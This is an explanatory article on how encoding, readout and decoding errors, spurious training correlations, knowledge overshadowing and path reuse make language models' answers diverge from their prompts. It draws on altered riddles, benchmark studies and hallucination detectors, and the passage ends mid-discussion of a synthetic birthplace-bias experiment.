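# How Encoding and Decoding Errors Make Language Models Diverge from Their Prompts

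## What does it mean for a response to diverge from its prompt, and at which stages can it happen?

A large language model is a neural network that responds to a user's prompt by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Prompt divergence occurs when the response contradicts the prompt, ignores part of it, or adds content that the prompt does not support. It is a type of hallucination, a term for any fluent output that is false or unsupported.

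If the prompt is "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", the response "A piano" contradicts half of the description, because a piano opens no locks. It would be right for a much more common riddle, about a thing that has keys but *can't* open locks. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote thirty pairs like this one, changing a few words of a well-known riddle so that a literal answer became correct (here a locksmith, or anyone else who carries keys). Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every item ten times with extended reasoning off. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the originals.

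Of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating a plain question as a trick. Recall of the original text seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. When models recalled a riddle better, they were more likely to answer it correctly and less likely to answer its altered version correctly. The models varied a lot on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 about 35%, although both solved over 95% of the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop with 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variants of them. On the variants, models often reproduced the stock solution to the original puzzle.

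### From prompt to token

To see where "A piano" could come from, it helps to follow the prompt through the model.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (thousands of them in a large model). The embedding for "keys" is the same in both riddles and in a sentence about computer keyboards, because only the later layers take context into account.

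Every token position keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gives the update at layer l as

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where x is the residual stream at one position, a is the contribution of attention and m that of a feed-forward network. Since the operation is addition, whatever one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

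Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it may draw on (the name "key" has nothing to do with the riddle). The dot product of the query with each key gives a relevance score. The layer turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the stream. In most current models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "keys" cannot reflect that the thing opens locks, because those words come later. The model can combine the two halves of the description only from "locks" onward, and the vector at the last position has to contain everything the answer depends on, including the small difference between "and can" and "but can't".

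The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It transforms the vector that attention has updated and adds the result back to that vector. If training has linked the pattern "has keys … what am I?" with pianos, the network can add a component that favours "piano" whatever the middle of the sentence contains.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, rescales it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. In the notation of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with h for the last vector, LN for the rescaling and W for the matrix, the logits are z = LN(h)W. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

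pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the model has already produced "A" and the only possible next tokens are "piano", "locksmith" and "keychain", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the other logits are.

A decoding rule then has to pick a token. Always taking the token with the highest score gives "piano" every time, while sampling at random in proportion to the probabilities gives "locksmith" about one time in four.

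The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the computation again for the next position. The vectors at earlier positions don't change, since they depend only on what precedes them, but every later position can draw on "piano" as well as the prompt. Fascendini and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation after each answer. A model that has output "A piano" generates that explanation with those words already in its input, and the most likely continuation is a reason why the answer is a piano.

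### Unfaithful and untrue

Faithfulness is agreement with the prompt, or with a source text inside it. Factuality is agreement with the world. An example from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark, pulls the two apart. The prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true and unfaithful. Changing the document or the response gives the other combinations:

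| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Document: Paris. Response: Paris. | Document: Mars. Response: Mars. |
| **Unfaithful** | Document: Mars. Response: Paris. | Document: Mars. Response: Cape Town. |

The bottom row of the table shows prompt divergence. Whether the top right cell is also a failure depends on the task. Someone who wants to know what a novel or a disputed contract contains needs the document's version, errors included, while someone planning a trip presumably does not want the document's claim about Mars.

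An older division sorts unfaithful text by where its material comes from. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that condense a BBC article into one sentence. They called an error intrinsic when the summary misuses material from the article, and extrinsic when it adds material not found there. One BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. In a summary of it, the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is an intrinsic error, because the article mentions Khan and a mayor but does not say they are the same man. "Nigel Goldsmith" is an extrinsic error, because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

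Annotators who compared summaries of 500 articles with their sources found hallucinated content in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of it was extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic content was wrong. Some was correct, as when one system dated an election to 2016 though the article gives no year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improve the summary, but noted that the field had not agreed on this. Under the definition used here, the added year is still a divergence, though a harmless one.

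Bang and colleagues have since redefined "extrinsic" as conflict with the training data, in cases where the input neither supports nor refutes the output. They keep "intrinsic" for conflict with the input. Under their definitions, a model whose training data end in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. "Extrinsic" can therefore refer to different errors in a 2020 paper and a recent benchmark. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

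*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. This seems right, and it matters for diagnosis because one can judge a response unfaithful by comparing it with the prompt, without learning what went wrong in the computation.

### The encoder and the decoder as suspects

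The practice of sorting these errors by the part of the model responsible comes from encoder-decoder models, which were commonly used for translation and summarization. The encoder turns the source text into vectors, and each position can draw on the words before and after it. A separate decoder then produces the output token by token, drawing on the encoder's vectors through a link called cross-attention.

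In their 2022 survey of hallucination in natural language generation, Ji and colleagues attributed hallucination to both the encoder and the decoder. An encoder can learn "wrong correlations between different parts of the training data", which makes the output diverge from the input. A decoder can attend to the wrong part of the encoded source and mix up facts about two similar entities. The rule for picking tokens can also contribute. Ji and colleagues cited a link between more hallucination and top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most likely tokens. They conjectured that this deliberate randomness makes the output less predictable and so more likely to contain unsupported content.

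The survey also listed other causes. Some training sets pair a source with a target text that adds information. In WikiBio, which matches biographical sentences with Wikipedia's fact boxes, 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the box, so a model trained on it is trained to add information. The other causes were memorized knowledge that overrides the input, and the mismatch between training, where a decoder continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own output.

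Two years earlier, Maynez and colleagues had similarly suspected that a poor representation of the document leads to intrinsic errors and a poorly informed decoder to extrinsic ones. But their annotators judged finished summaries, which cannot show what happened inside the systems that wrote them.

Most current models have no separate encoder. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, call decoder-only modeling dominant, and according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) the term "LLM" has mainly meant decoder-only models since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. (The older design may have been dropped too quickly. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models that Zhang and colleagues built, with up to about 8 billion parameters, did as well as comparable decoder-only models or better on various tasks.)

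In a decoder-only model, the same stack of layers processes both the prompt and the response. Ji and colleagues classed attending to the wrong source as a decoder fault, but in these models it happens in the same attention layers that build the representation of the prompt, so it is hard to say where misreading the prompt ends and misusing it begins. Picking tokens too freely is still a separate fault, because it happens after the network has computed the next token's probabilities. The terms are also confusing, because "decoder" now refers to the whole network while "decoding" usually refers to choosing tokens.

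### Encoding, readout and decoding

Generation in these models can be divided into three stages. Encoding turns tokens, including those the model has just produced, into internal vectors, layer by layer. Readout converts the last vector into logits. Decoding chooses a token based on those logits.

The same response, "A piano", could come from any of them. The link between riddles about keys and pianos may outweigh the words "can open locks" during encoding, so that no vector ever represents something that opens locks. The vectors may represent it, but "piano" still gets the highest logit. Or "locksmith" may get the highest logit, but a random draw picks "piano" anyway. The remedies differ, since a stricter rule for picking tokens fixes the third case but not the other two. With the made-up logits above, such a rule would do harm, because "piano" has the highest logit and only a random draw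 can produce "locksmith".

Readout is the least obvious of the three stages because it is a single matrix multiplication. It can still cause divergence, since a token's logit depends on how far the final vector points in that token's direction, and the vector can carry a good deal of information in directions that barely change the ranking. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers told a model to keep a fact secret and then recovered information about it from the intermediate layers. The residual stream evidently contained information that the final logits did not show. The researchers intended this gap, so the result shows only that such gaps exist, not how often they cause errors. The boundary between encoding and readout is also blurred, since information can be present in a middle layer and fade before the last one.

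*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) instead sorts the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the data, in training or at inference. This scheme is compatible with the division into encoding and decoding errors. For example, an unbalanced training set is a data problem that shows up as an encoding error when someone types in the riddle.

### Instruments for looking inside

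Researchers examine a model's internal vectors because the text of a response does not show the stage at which it diverged from the prompt. *PatchLens* distinguishes techniques that observe a model's internal state from techniques that change it. Of the four techniques below, only activation patching changes the internal state.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the thing in a riddle can open locks. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information but not that the model's later computation uses it, a warning that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats from earlier work.

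The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final readout to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It shows which tokens that layer already favours, so one could see "piano" overtake "locksmith" in later layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes that the method can be unreliable on some models. A variant called the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

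Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the procedure for a "clean" prompt and a counterfactual one. For example, researchers could reword a prompt so that it no longer resembles the famous riddle, then copy a vector from that run into the run on the original prompt. If the logit of "piano" falls, the replaced vector contributed to the wrong answer.

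A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while using few features at once. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels, so researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for. Each feature is expected to match a concept a person can name, but *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) calls this a hypothesis.

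## How do correlations in the training text become wrong associations in the model?

A model learns the link between "has keys" and "piano" during training, when it repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on p, not on how the model computed it, so on the original riddle, a model that uses every word can get the same loss as one that uses only "has keys" and "what am I?"

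A spurious correlation is a regularity that predicts well on average but fails in the case at hand. Such correlations survive training because correcting them often reduces the loss very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 training texts are identical except for one detail, which determines whether they end in "piano" (99 texts) or "locksmith" (one text). A model that ignores the detail and predicts "piano" with 99% probability has an average loss of about 0.056 (using natural logarithms), while a model that uses the detail can reach zero. If the two endings were equally common, ignoring the detail would give a loss of 0.69, so learning it would reduce the loss about twelve times as much. Training therefore favours using the detail in both cases, but only weakly when one ending is rare.

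A model could avoid wrong associations by storing every training text whole, but it has too few parameters. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that, to reach near-zero loss on a training set without duplicates, a model needs parameters in proportion to the number of examples. The open model Olmo-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 3 trillion tokens, which is more than 400 tokens per parameter. Most long sequences also occur only once in the training text, so a new prompt seldom matches a stored sequence from start to finish. The model therefore has to predict from parts of the prompt that it has seen in training, and those parts may not include the words that matter.

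### Subsequence associations

Sun and colleagues built a theory around subsequences. A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens without reordering the rest. For example, "successful singer … El" is a subsequence of "The successful singer was born in New York. He is El", although the words are not all next to each other.

The measure Ψ (psi) gives the strength of the association between a subsequence s of the input and a subsequence o of the output:

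Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output) ]

The numerator is the probability that o appears in the response when the prompt contains s, and the denominator is the probability that o appears in the response to any prompt. If s makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and Ψ is 0. A Ψ of 3.0 means that o is about 20 times as likely as usual when s is present, and a negative Ψ means that s makes o less likely. Dividing by the overall probability keeps a name from counting as associated with everything just because the model produces it often. Researchers estimate Ψ from samples, because computing it exactly would require covering every prompt that people might type.

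A proposition then adds the associations up. For a given prompt,

log P(o in output | prompt) = log P(o in output) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

where the sum runs over all the subsequences of the prompt. The proof assumes that the subsequences occur independently of one another, both in general and among the cases where o appears in the output. Real subsequences are not independent. Every prompt that contains "born in New York" also contains "New York", and the sum counts both. Sun and colleagues offer this part of the theory as an intuition and not as a rigorous account, and it works best that way: different parts of a prompt push an output up or down, and the pushes roughly add on a logarithmic scale.

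Now take a wrong output and a right one that compete for the same position. If both are about equally likely overall, the wrong one wins when its associations with the prompt have the larger sum. Often a single strong trigger on each side dominates, and the condition reduces to

Ψ(wrong, its trigger) > Ψ(right, its trigger)

In the main example, Olmo-7B continues a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model favours Elton John, who was not born there, because "successful singer" and "El" are strongly associated with him and "born in New York" does too little to offset this. When Sun and colleagues added the sentence "He never watched the Lion King", Elton John became even more likely. The sentence is hardly evidence for him, since he wrote songs for the film and has presumably seen it. But the words "Lion King"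 are associated with him, and they make him more likely regardless of what the sentence says about the film.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of such an effect. If the associations sum to 3.0 for Elton John and 1.2 for Elvis Crespo, the difference is 1.8, and the odds are e^1.8, or about 6 to 1, in favor of the wrong name. If the Lion King sentence adds 1.5 for Elton John and nothing for Elvis Crespo, the difference becomes 3.3 and the odds rise to about 27 to 1. These odds are too low because they assume that both names are equally likely overall. If the model produced "Elton John" ten times as often as "Elvis Crespo" across all prompts, both odds would be ten times higher.

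The same condition covers a second kind of error, which happens with rare facts, when neither answer has a strong association with the prompt. The two sums are close, so a small change in wording or a random draw can determine the answer. Sun and colleagues give the example of an obscure question to GPT-4o about a family relationship, where the right answer was a niece. Repeated sampling can help reveal such an error because the answers vary. It is less useful for the Elton John error, because the model would give that answer almost every time.

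Sun and colleagues construct transformer weights that compute with subsequences, which proves that a transformer could do so. In their construction, attention finds the first half of a subsequence at an earlier position, and the feed-forward network joins it to the second half. Each further layer can double the length, so a subsequence of eight tokens takes about three layers. The residual stream then holds a weighted sum of vectors, one for each stored subsequence ending at the current token. These vectors are nearly at right angles, so they barely interfere with each other. The last layer turns each vector into a contribution to the logits. The proof shows only that such weights exist, and trained models may well do something messier.

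In a simplified transformer, the training signal for associating a subsequence with what follows it has an upper limit proportional to how often the subsequence occurs multiplied by how far the model's predictions after it are from the true proportions. If a common subsequence occurs in one training example in a thousand and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points, its limit is still about 55 times higher than that of a rare subsequence that occurs in one example in a million, with predictions off by 90 points. Training can therefore refine frequent associations for a long time while rare ones stay badly wrong.

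The evidence from a real model is correlational. Sun and colleagues used an algorithm that searches a prompt for the subsequence behind an error (the trigger) to collect pairs of triggers and wrong outputs from the instruction-tuned version of Olmo-7B. They searched some 400 million training documents to see how often a document with the trigger also contained the wrong output. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 with how often the model repeated the error when the researchers placed the trigger in other text. The errors evidently follow the statistics of the training text fairly closely, but a correlation over selected triggers does not measure how much of the model's total error arises this way.

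### Knowledge overshadowing

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies imbalance between two competing facts, which the theory of subsequence associations does not treat separately. In a prompt with several conditions, such as "female" and "AI scientist", one condition overshadows another when the model's predictions are about the same with or without the second condition. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, Olmo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein.

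Olmo's training text is public, so the competing conditions can be counted. For the AI scientists, the text mentions the male version 431 times and never mentions the female one. For Einstein, affirmative mentions outnumber negated ones by only 11,365 to 7,265, or about 1.6 to 1. So a large imbalance does not seem necessary for the model to overlook a condition, at least when that condition is one short word in a long question.

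A year later, the team turned these observations into a quantitative law in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They start with two sets of training statements that share some tokens. Each statement also has a distinctive part that determines the correct answer. The popular set has m statements and the less popular set has n. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the distinctive part of a less popular statement but gives the popular answer.

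Their main example is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". The words "North Korea" overshadowed "singer". Three quantities describe such a case:

- Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the number of popular statements for each less popular one.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the shared and distinctive parts together, divided by the length of the distinctive part. In the example "singer" is one token and the other words make six, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7.
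- The relative hallucination rate, R, is the rate at which the model gives the popular answer where it is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer where it is right.

R is the rate at which a model gives the popular answer when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer when it is right. If a model gives the popular answer to 90% of the prompts that call for it and to 45% of the prompts that don't, R is 0.5. Dividing the rates helps separate overshadowing from failure to learn, since a model that has learned neither set of statements could have a low rate of wrong popular answers because it never gives that answer.

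The altered riddle about keys fits the scheme, and its distinctive part is "and can". If we count words instead of tokens, L is 9/2, or 4.5.

The law itself is a set of three straight lines on a logarithmic scale:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

S is the number of parameters in the model, and the Greek letters and the values with subscript 0 are constants fitted to data. According to the first line, going from 5 to 10 popular statements per rare one raises R as much as going from 50 to 100.

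To fit the lines, Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial statements made of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. These statements had no meaning, so only the chosen ratios could favour one answer. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing only one at a time. The data set was tiny for a language model (the paper gives its size as both 1.96 million and 19.6 million tokens).

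The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English and used the lines from the random-token experiments to predict the results. The tasks covered times, locations, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and conflicting instructions. In one location set, five different events had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul", and the model tended to give "Dubai" for all six. In the conflict task, the less popular prompt asked for a quotation ending in "thoughts" and began "Actions speak louder than". Completing the proverb with "words" is a clear case of prompt divergence, because the prompt states the required word. On average, the predicted rates were off by 8.0% of the actual rates.

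That is good agreement for a rule carried over from meaningless tokens to English, but the lines cannot rise past 100%. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that the rate for Llama-2-7B was 78.5% at 10 to 1 and had reached 100% at 100 to 1. There is also no formula for the combined effect of changes in popularity, length and size, which all differ between any two real prompts and models.

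The training data in these experiments included the correct answers to the rare prompts, but popular answers still competed with them. In the 2024 fine-tuning tests, Llama-2-7B's rate on questions about when an event took place was 45.7% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 70.5% at 100 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as over-generalisation. They argue that the better a pattern carries over to new cases, the more easily it spreads to cases where it is false. They also derive a mathematical limit on a model's error on new examples of the popular pattern, which gets tighter as popularity and relative length increase. One term in the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of popular statements, so a hundred times as many statements make that term ten times smaller. The limit helps explain why a popular pattern carries over to new cases, but not why it spreads to cases where it is false,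 because it applies only to the popular statements and not to the rare ones.

Because the training data of commercial models are secret, Zhang and colleagues could vary only relative length when testing them. In 2025 they asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, a famous thought experiment in which a living cat has a 50% chance of survival. The model gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description listed the dead cat among the contents of the box. These are single examples, but they match the prediction that a short distinctive word has less influence on the answer as the familiar text around it grows. The team used the same idea in CoDA, a decoding method designed to give overshadowed words more weight.

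### Do larger models overshadow more?

The third line of the law implies that bigger models should diverge from their prompts more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to compression. They think larger models, which are better at extracting general patterns, more easily merge a rare statement into a common one.

The support for it is weaker than for the effects of popularity and length. Much of the range in size comes from comparing different families of models, such as Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral, which also differ in design and earlier training. Pythia is a family of open models that differ mainly in size, so it offers a cleaner comparison. These are the 2024 results on random tokens, as the percentage of rare prompts that received the popular answer:

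| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |

The largest model has over 17 times as many parameters as the smallest and averages 5 points higher. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it does slightly better. In every row, popularity affects the results far more than model size does.

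The rate of overshadowing also depends on when in training it is measured. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token data and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. The rate rose, stayed high for a while and then fell. In larger models it rose sooner and fell sooner and faster. A larger model would therefore look worse than a smaller one in an early test, but could look better in a later one.

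Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to changes in how much of the loss comes from rare statements. At first nearly all of the loss comes from popular statements, so training mainly reduces the loss on those, and the model starts giving the popular answer to every prompt that resembles them. Once the model has learned the popular statements, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones, and training mainly reduces that. Recovery took longer with larger data sets because they contained more rare statements to learn. This may be the more relevant result for commercial models, which learn from enormous collections of text and see much of it only a few times.

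Larger models make fewer errors when popular facts don't compete with rare ones. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts from a database, each of which appeared once per pass. For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training gave fewer false answers. After the longest training, the largest model still gave wrong answers for about 5% of the facts in its training data, or about 1.5% when it always chose the most likely token. Adding more facts raised the error rate for a model of a given size.

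A model's overall error rate can fall while its overshadowing rate does not, because the two rates reflect different errors. A larger model recalls more facts, so it makes fewer errors from missing knowledge. It also favors the popular answer more strongly, which makes it more likely to be wrong on the few prompts that call for another one. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), an early comparison of open models, found a similar pattern. Going from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised GPT-Neo's factuality score by 3.3 points and its faithfulness score by 1.8. The smallest GPT-Neo followed instructions better than larger ones, apparently because the larger ones made stronger predictions about how a text should continue.

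*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found similar results in programming. It tested models on requests for code that no one could write correctly. When the task was theoretically impossible, the rate at which models produced a false solution fell from 0.84 among the smallest models to 0.32 among the largest. When the request named a plausible software package that does not exist, the rate fell only from 0.88 to 0.61. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, had the same overall rate of 0.46. A made-up package name looks much like thousands of real ones, and requests that name a package are usually followed by code that imports it.

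Overshadowing is not an inevitable result of capability. In Fascendini and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had learned the original riddles about equally well but performed very differently on the altered ones.

### Path reuse and path compression

In overshadowing, one answer displaces another. Many prompts require a chain of reasoning steps, and a model can replace the chain in the prompt with one it remembers from training. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with graphs made of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. A node might stand for a person and a link for a relation such as "is supervised by". A chain of reasoning is then a path from one node to another.

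In one task, the prompt lists some of the links and names a start and a destination, and the model must write a path that uses only the listed links. If the prompt lists John → Kim and Kim → Scott, the correct path from John to Scott is John → Kim → Scott. But if other training prompts contained a direct link from John to Scott, the model may output that link even though this prompt does not list it. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse.

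In one experiment, researchers cut down a 10-node graph in 225,808 different ways, which gave almost 4 million training examples. They trained a small model from scratch and gave its paths two scores, one for whether the links existed anywhere in the full graph and one for whether they were in the prompt. The full-graph score rose earlier. For a time, the model produced paths that were valid in the full graph but not for the prompt, and it learned only later to keep to the links listed in the prompt.

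The model got through this phase when trained on 20% of the examples, but it never did with 0.1%, or roughly 4,000 examples, even though its loss kept falling. This is because, in such a small world, the same few links recur in every example, so the model learns them quickly, but learning to check them against a list helps only across many different lists.

Path compression also arises in a task where the prompt gives only the start and the destination, and the model must recall the links. Dai and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 nodes grouped into communities, with many links inside each community and few between communities. The models became nearly perfect and then got worse with more training. On a graph with 100 communities, accuracy fell from 97.0% after 7 passes through the data to 83.1% after 49. On a graph with 10 communities and dense links inside them, accuracy hardly changed. The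 models usually erred by skipping intermediate nodes, most often jumping to a node three links away.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the model confuses being linked with occurring close together in the training text. They describe its predictions as a mixture of one-step and two-step moves, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. Take a node v with no direct link to u, and count the intermediate nodes that lead from v to u. The model will prefer the false shortcut to a true next step if

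λ₂/λ₁ > 1 / Σ (1/outdeg(m))

where the sum runs over the intermediate nodes m, and outdeg(m) is the number of links that leave m. (This assumes that no two-step route leads to the true next node.) If David is connected to Scott only through Kim, and Kim has ten outgoing links, λ₂ has to be more than ten times λ₁. If David can reach Scott through four people with two outgoing links each, the sum is 2, and λ₂ needs to be only more than half of λ₁. A shortcut is thus most tempting where many routes lead to the same place and there are few other places to go.

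The derivation assumes that the next step depends only on the current node, but the trained model is also given the destination, so the derivation is only a plausible sketch of the cause. Dai and colleagues also report that compressed paths jump towards well-connected nodes. In their example, the average number of outgoing links at the wrongly predicted nodes rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation while accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, so any tendency for errors to favour well-connected nodes is slight.

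Path compression is in itself a factual error rather than a divergence from the prompt, because it happens without any context to contradict. It can later cause divergence if the model applies a false shortcut to a prompt that spells out the intermediate steps.

Two further experiments used language. In one, Gemini wrote short stories from paths through a 500-person graph, and models with 6 to 24 layers were trained on the stories. In the other, a four-layer model was trained on DocRED, a collection of documents with hand-labelled relations. In both, the models followed the full paths best early in training and skipped more steps later, and extra layers did not prevent this. On the synthetic graphs, further training could partly correct the problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid links raised accuracy by up to about 0.3, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it by up to about 0.2.

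### What the three accounts predict

The three accounts are nearly the same for the riddle about keys. "Has keys" and "what am I?" are strongly associated with "piano". The two words that reverse the meaning are short, and the text around them is familiar. The model can also recall a memorised answer to the question without working through the description. Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on the altered version of a riddle they remembered well, but this fits all three accounts and so does not help to choose between them.

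The two explanations predict different effects from more training. Path reuse should fade as a model sees more varied contexts, while path compression should get worse with repetition. Huang and colleagues saw overshadowing first grow and then shrink. Hron and colleagues found both tendencies in the same models. Training for more than 20 passes through the data minimised errors on facts the models had seen, but eventually increased errors on facts they hadn't. Large models are usually trained for far fewer passes. But a popular fact can occur thousands of times in a single pass, in different words, so the number of passes is a poor measure of how much repetition a model has had.

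The accounts also differ in how closely their evidence resembles real use. The evidence for path reuse comes from a graph of ten nodes, small enough for a model to memorize every link, and the tests with stories and documents covered only compression. The law of overshadowing comes from tests on random tokens, and its extension to English relies on invented facts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure popularity accurately in large natural collections of text, so no one can yet determine P for an everyday prompt. The account based on subsequence associations uses the least realistic mathematics, but its test is the most realistic because Sun and colleagues compared an actual model's errors with its training data.

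Adding a sentence with no link to either answer could help distinguish the last two explanations. If only associations count, the sentence should leave the odds unchanged. If relative length also matters, the sentence should make the model more likely to overlook a short distinctive word. The dead cat example can't distinguish the two explanations, because the longer version of that prompt also mentioned a radioactive item, which is a strong cue for the original thought experiment.

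## Can confidence or internal signals expose an error caused by a spurious correlation?

A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthplace spreads its probability over many cities, so its answer has a low probability and tends to change from one sample to the next. Many error-detection methods rely on this. Lamba and colleagues describe confidence as a proxy for correctness, and *HACK* (2025) cites several earlier studies that linked hallucination to low certainty. A spurious correlation could break this link by concentrating the probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

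### What the detectors measure

Some detectors use only the probabilities of output tokens. Perplexity summarises how probable the model's answer was under its own predictions:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and higher values count as a warning. Entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, covers all the tokens the model could have produced at a position. It is zero when one token has all the probability. With the made-up logits for "piano", "locksmith" and "keychain", it is 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Window entropy applies the same formula to a short stretch of text, so one uncertain name still stands out in a long answer.

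Self-consistency requires only the text of the answers. The user asks the same question several times and counts how many answers agree with the most common one. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The user can also ask the model to rate its confidence.

Other detectors use signals from inside the network. The attention score is the sum of the logarithms of the weights that each position in an attention head gives to itself, and a high score counts as a warning. Researchers can also train a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones.

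Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested these detectors on a correlation whose strength they could set. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The last name determines an attribute with probability ρ (rho); otherwise the attribute is drawn at random from all possible values. The scheme imitates real patterns, such as the link between last names ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces.

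The team trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people, using 50 different wordings for each person, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. For the detection test, they created new people by changing the middle names of 2,000 people from the training text. If the training text describes Gracie Tessa Howell, the test might ask where Gracie Yasmin Howell was born. Nobody in the data has that name, so any city the model names is a hallucination. The detector has to distinguish these hallucinations from correct answers about the original people.

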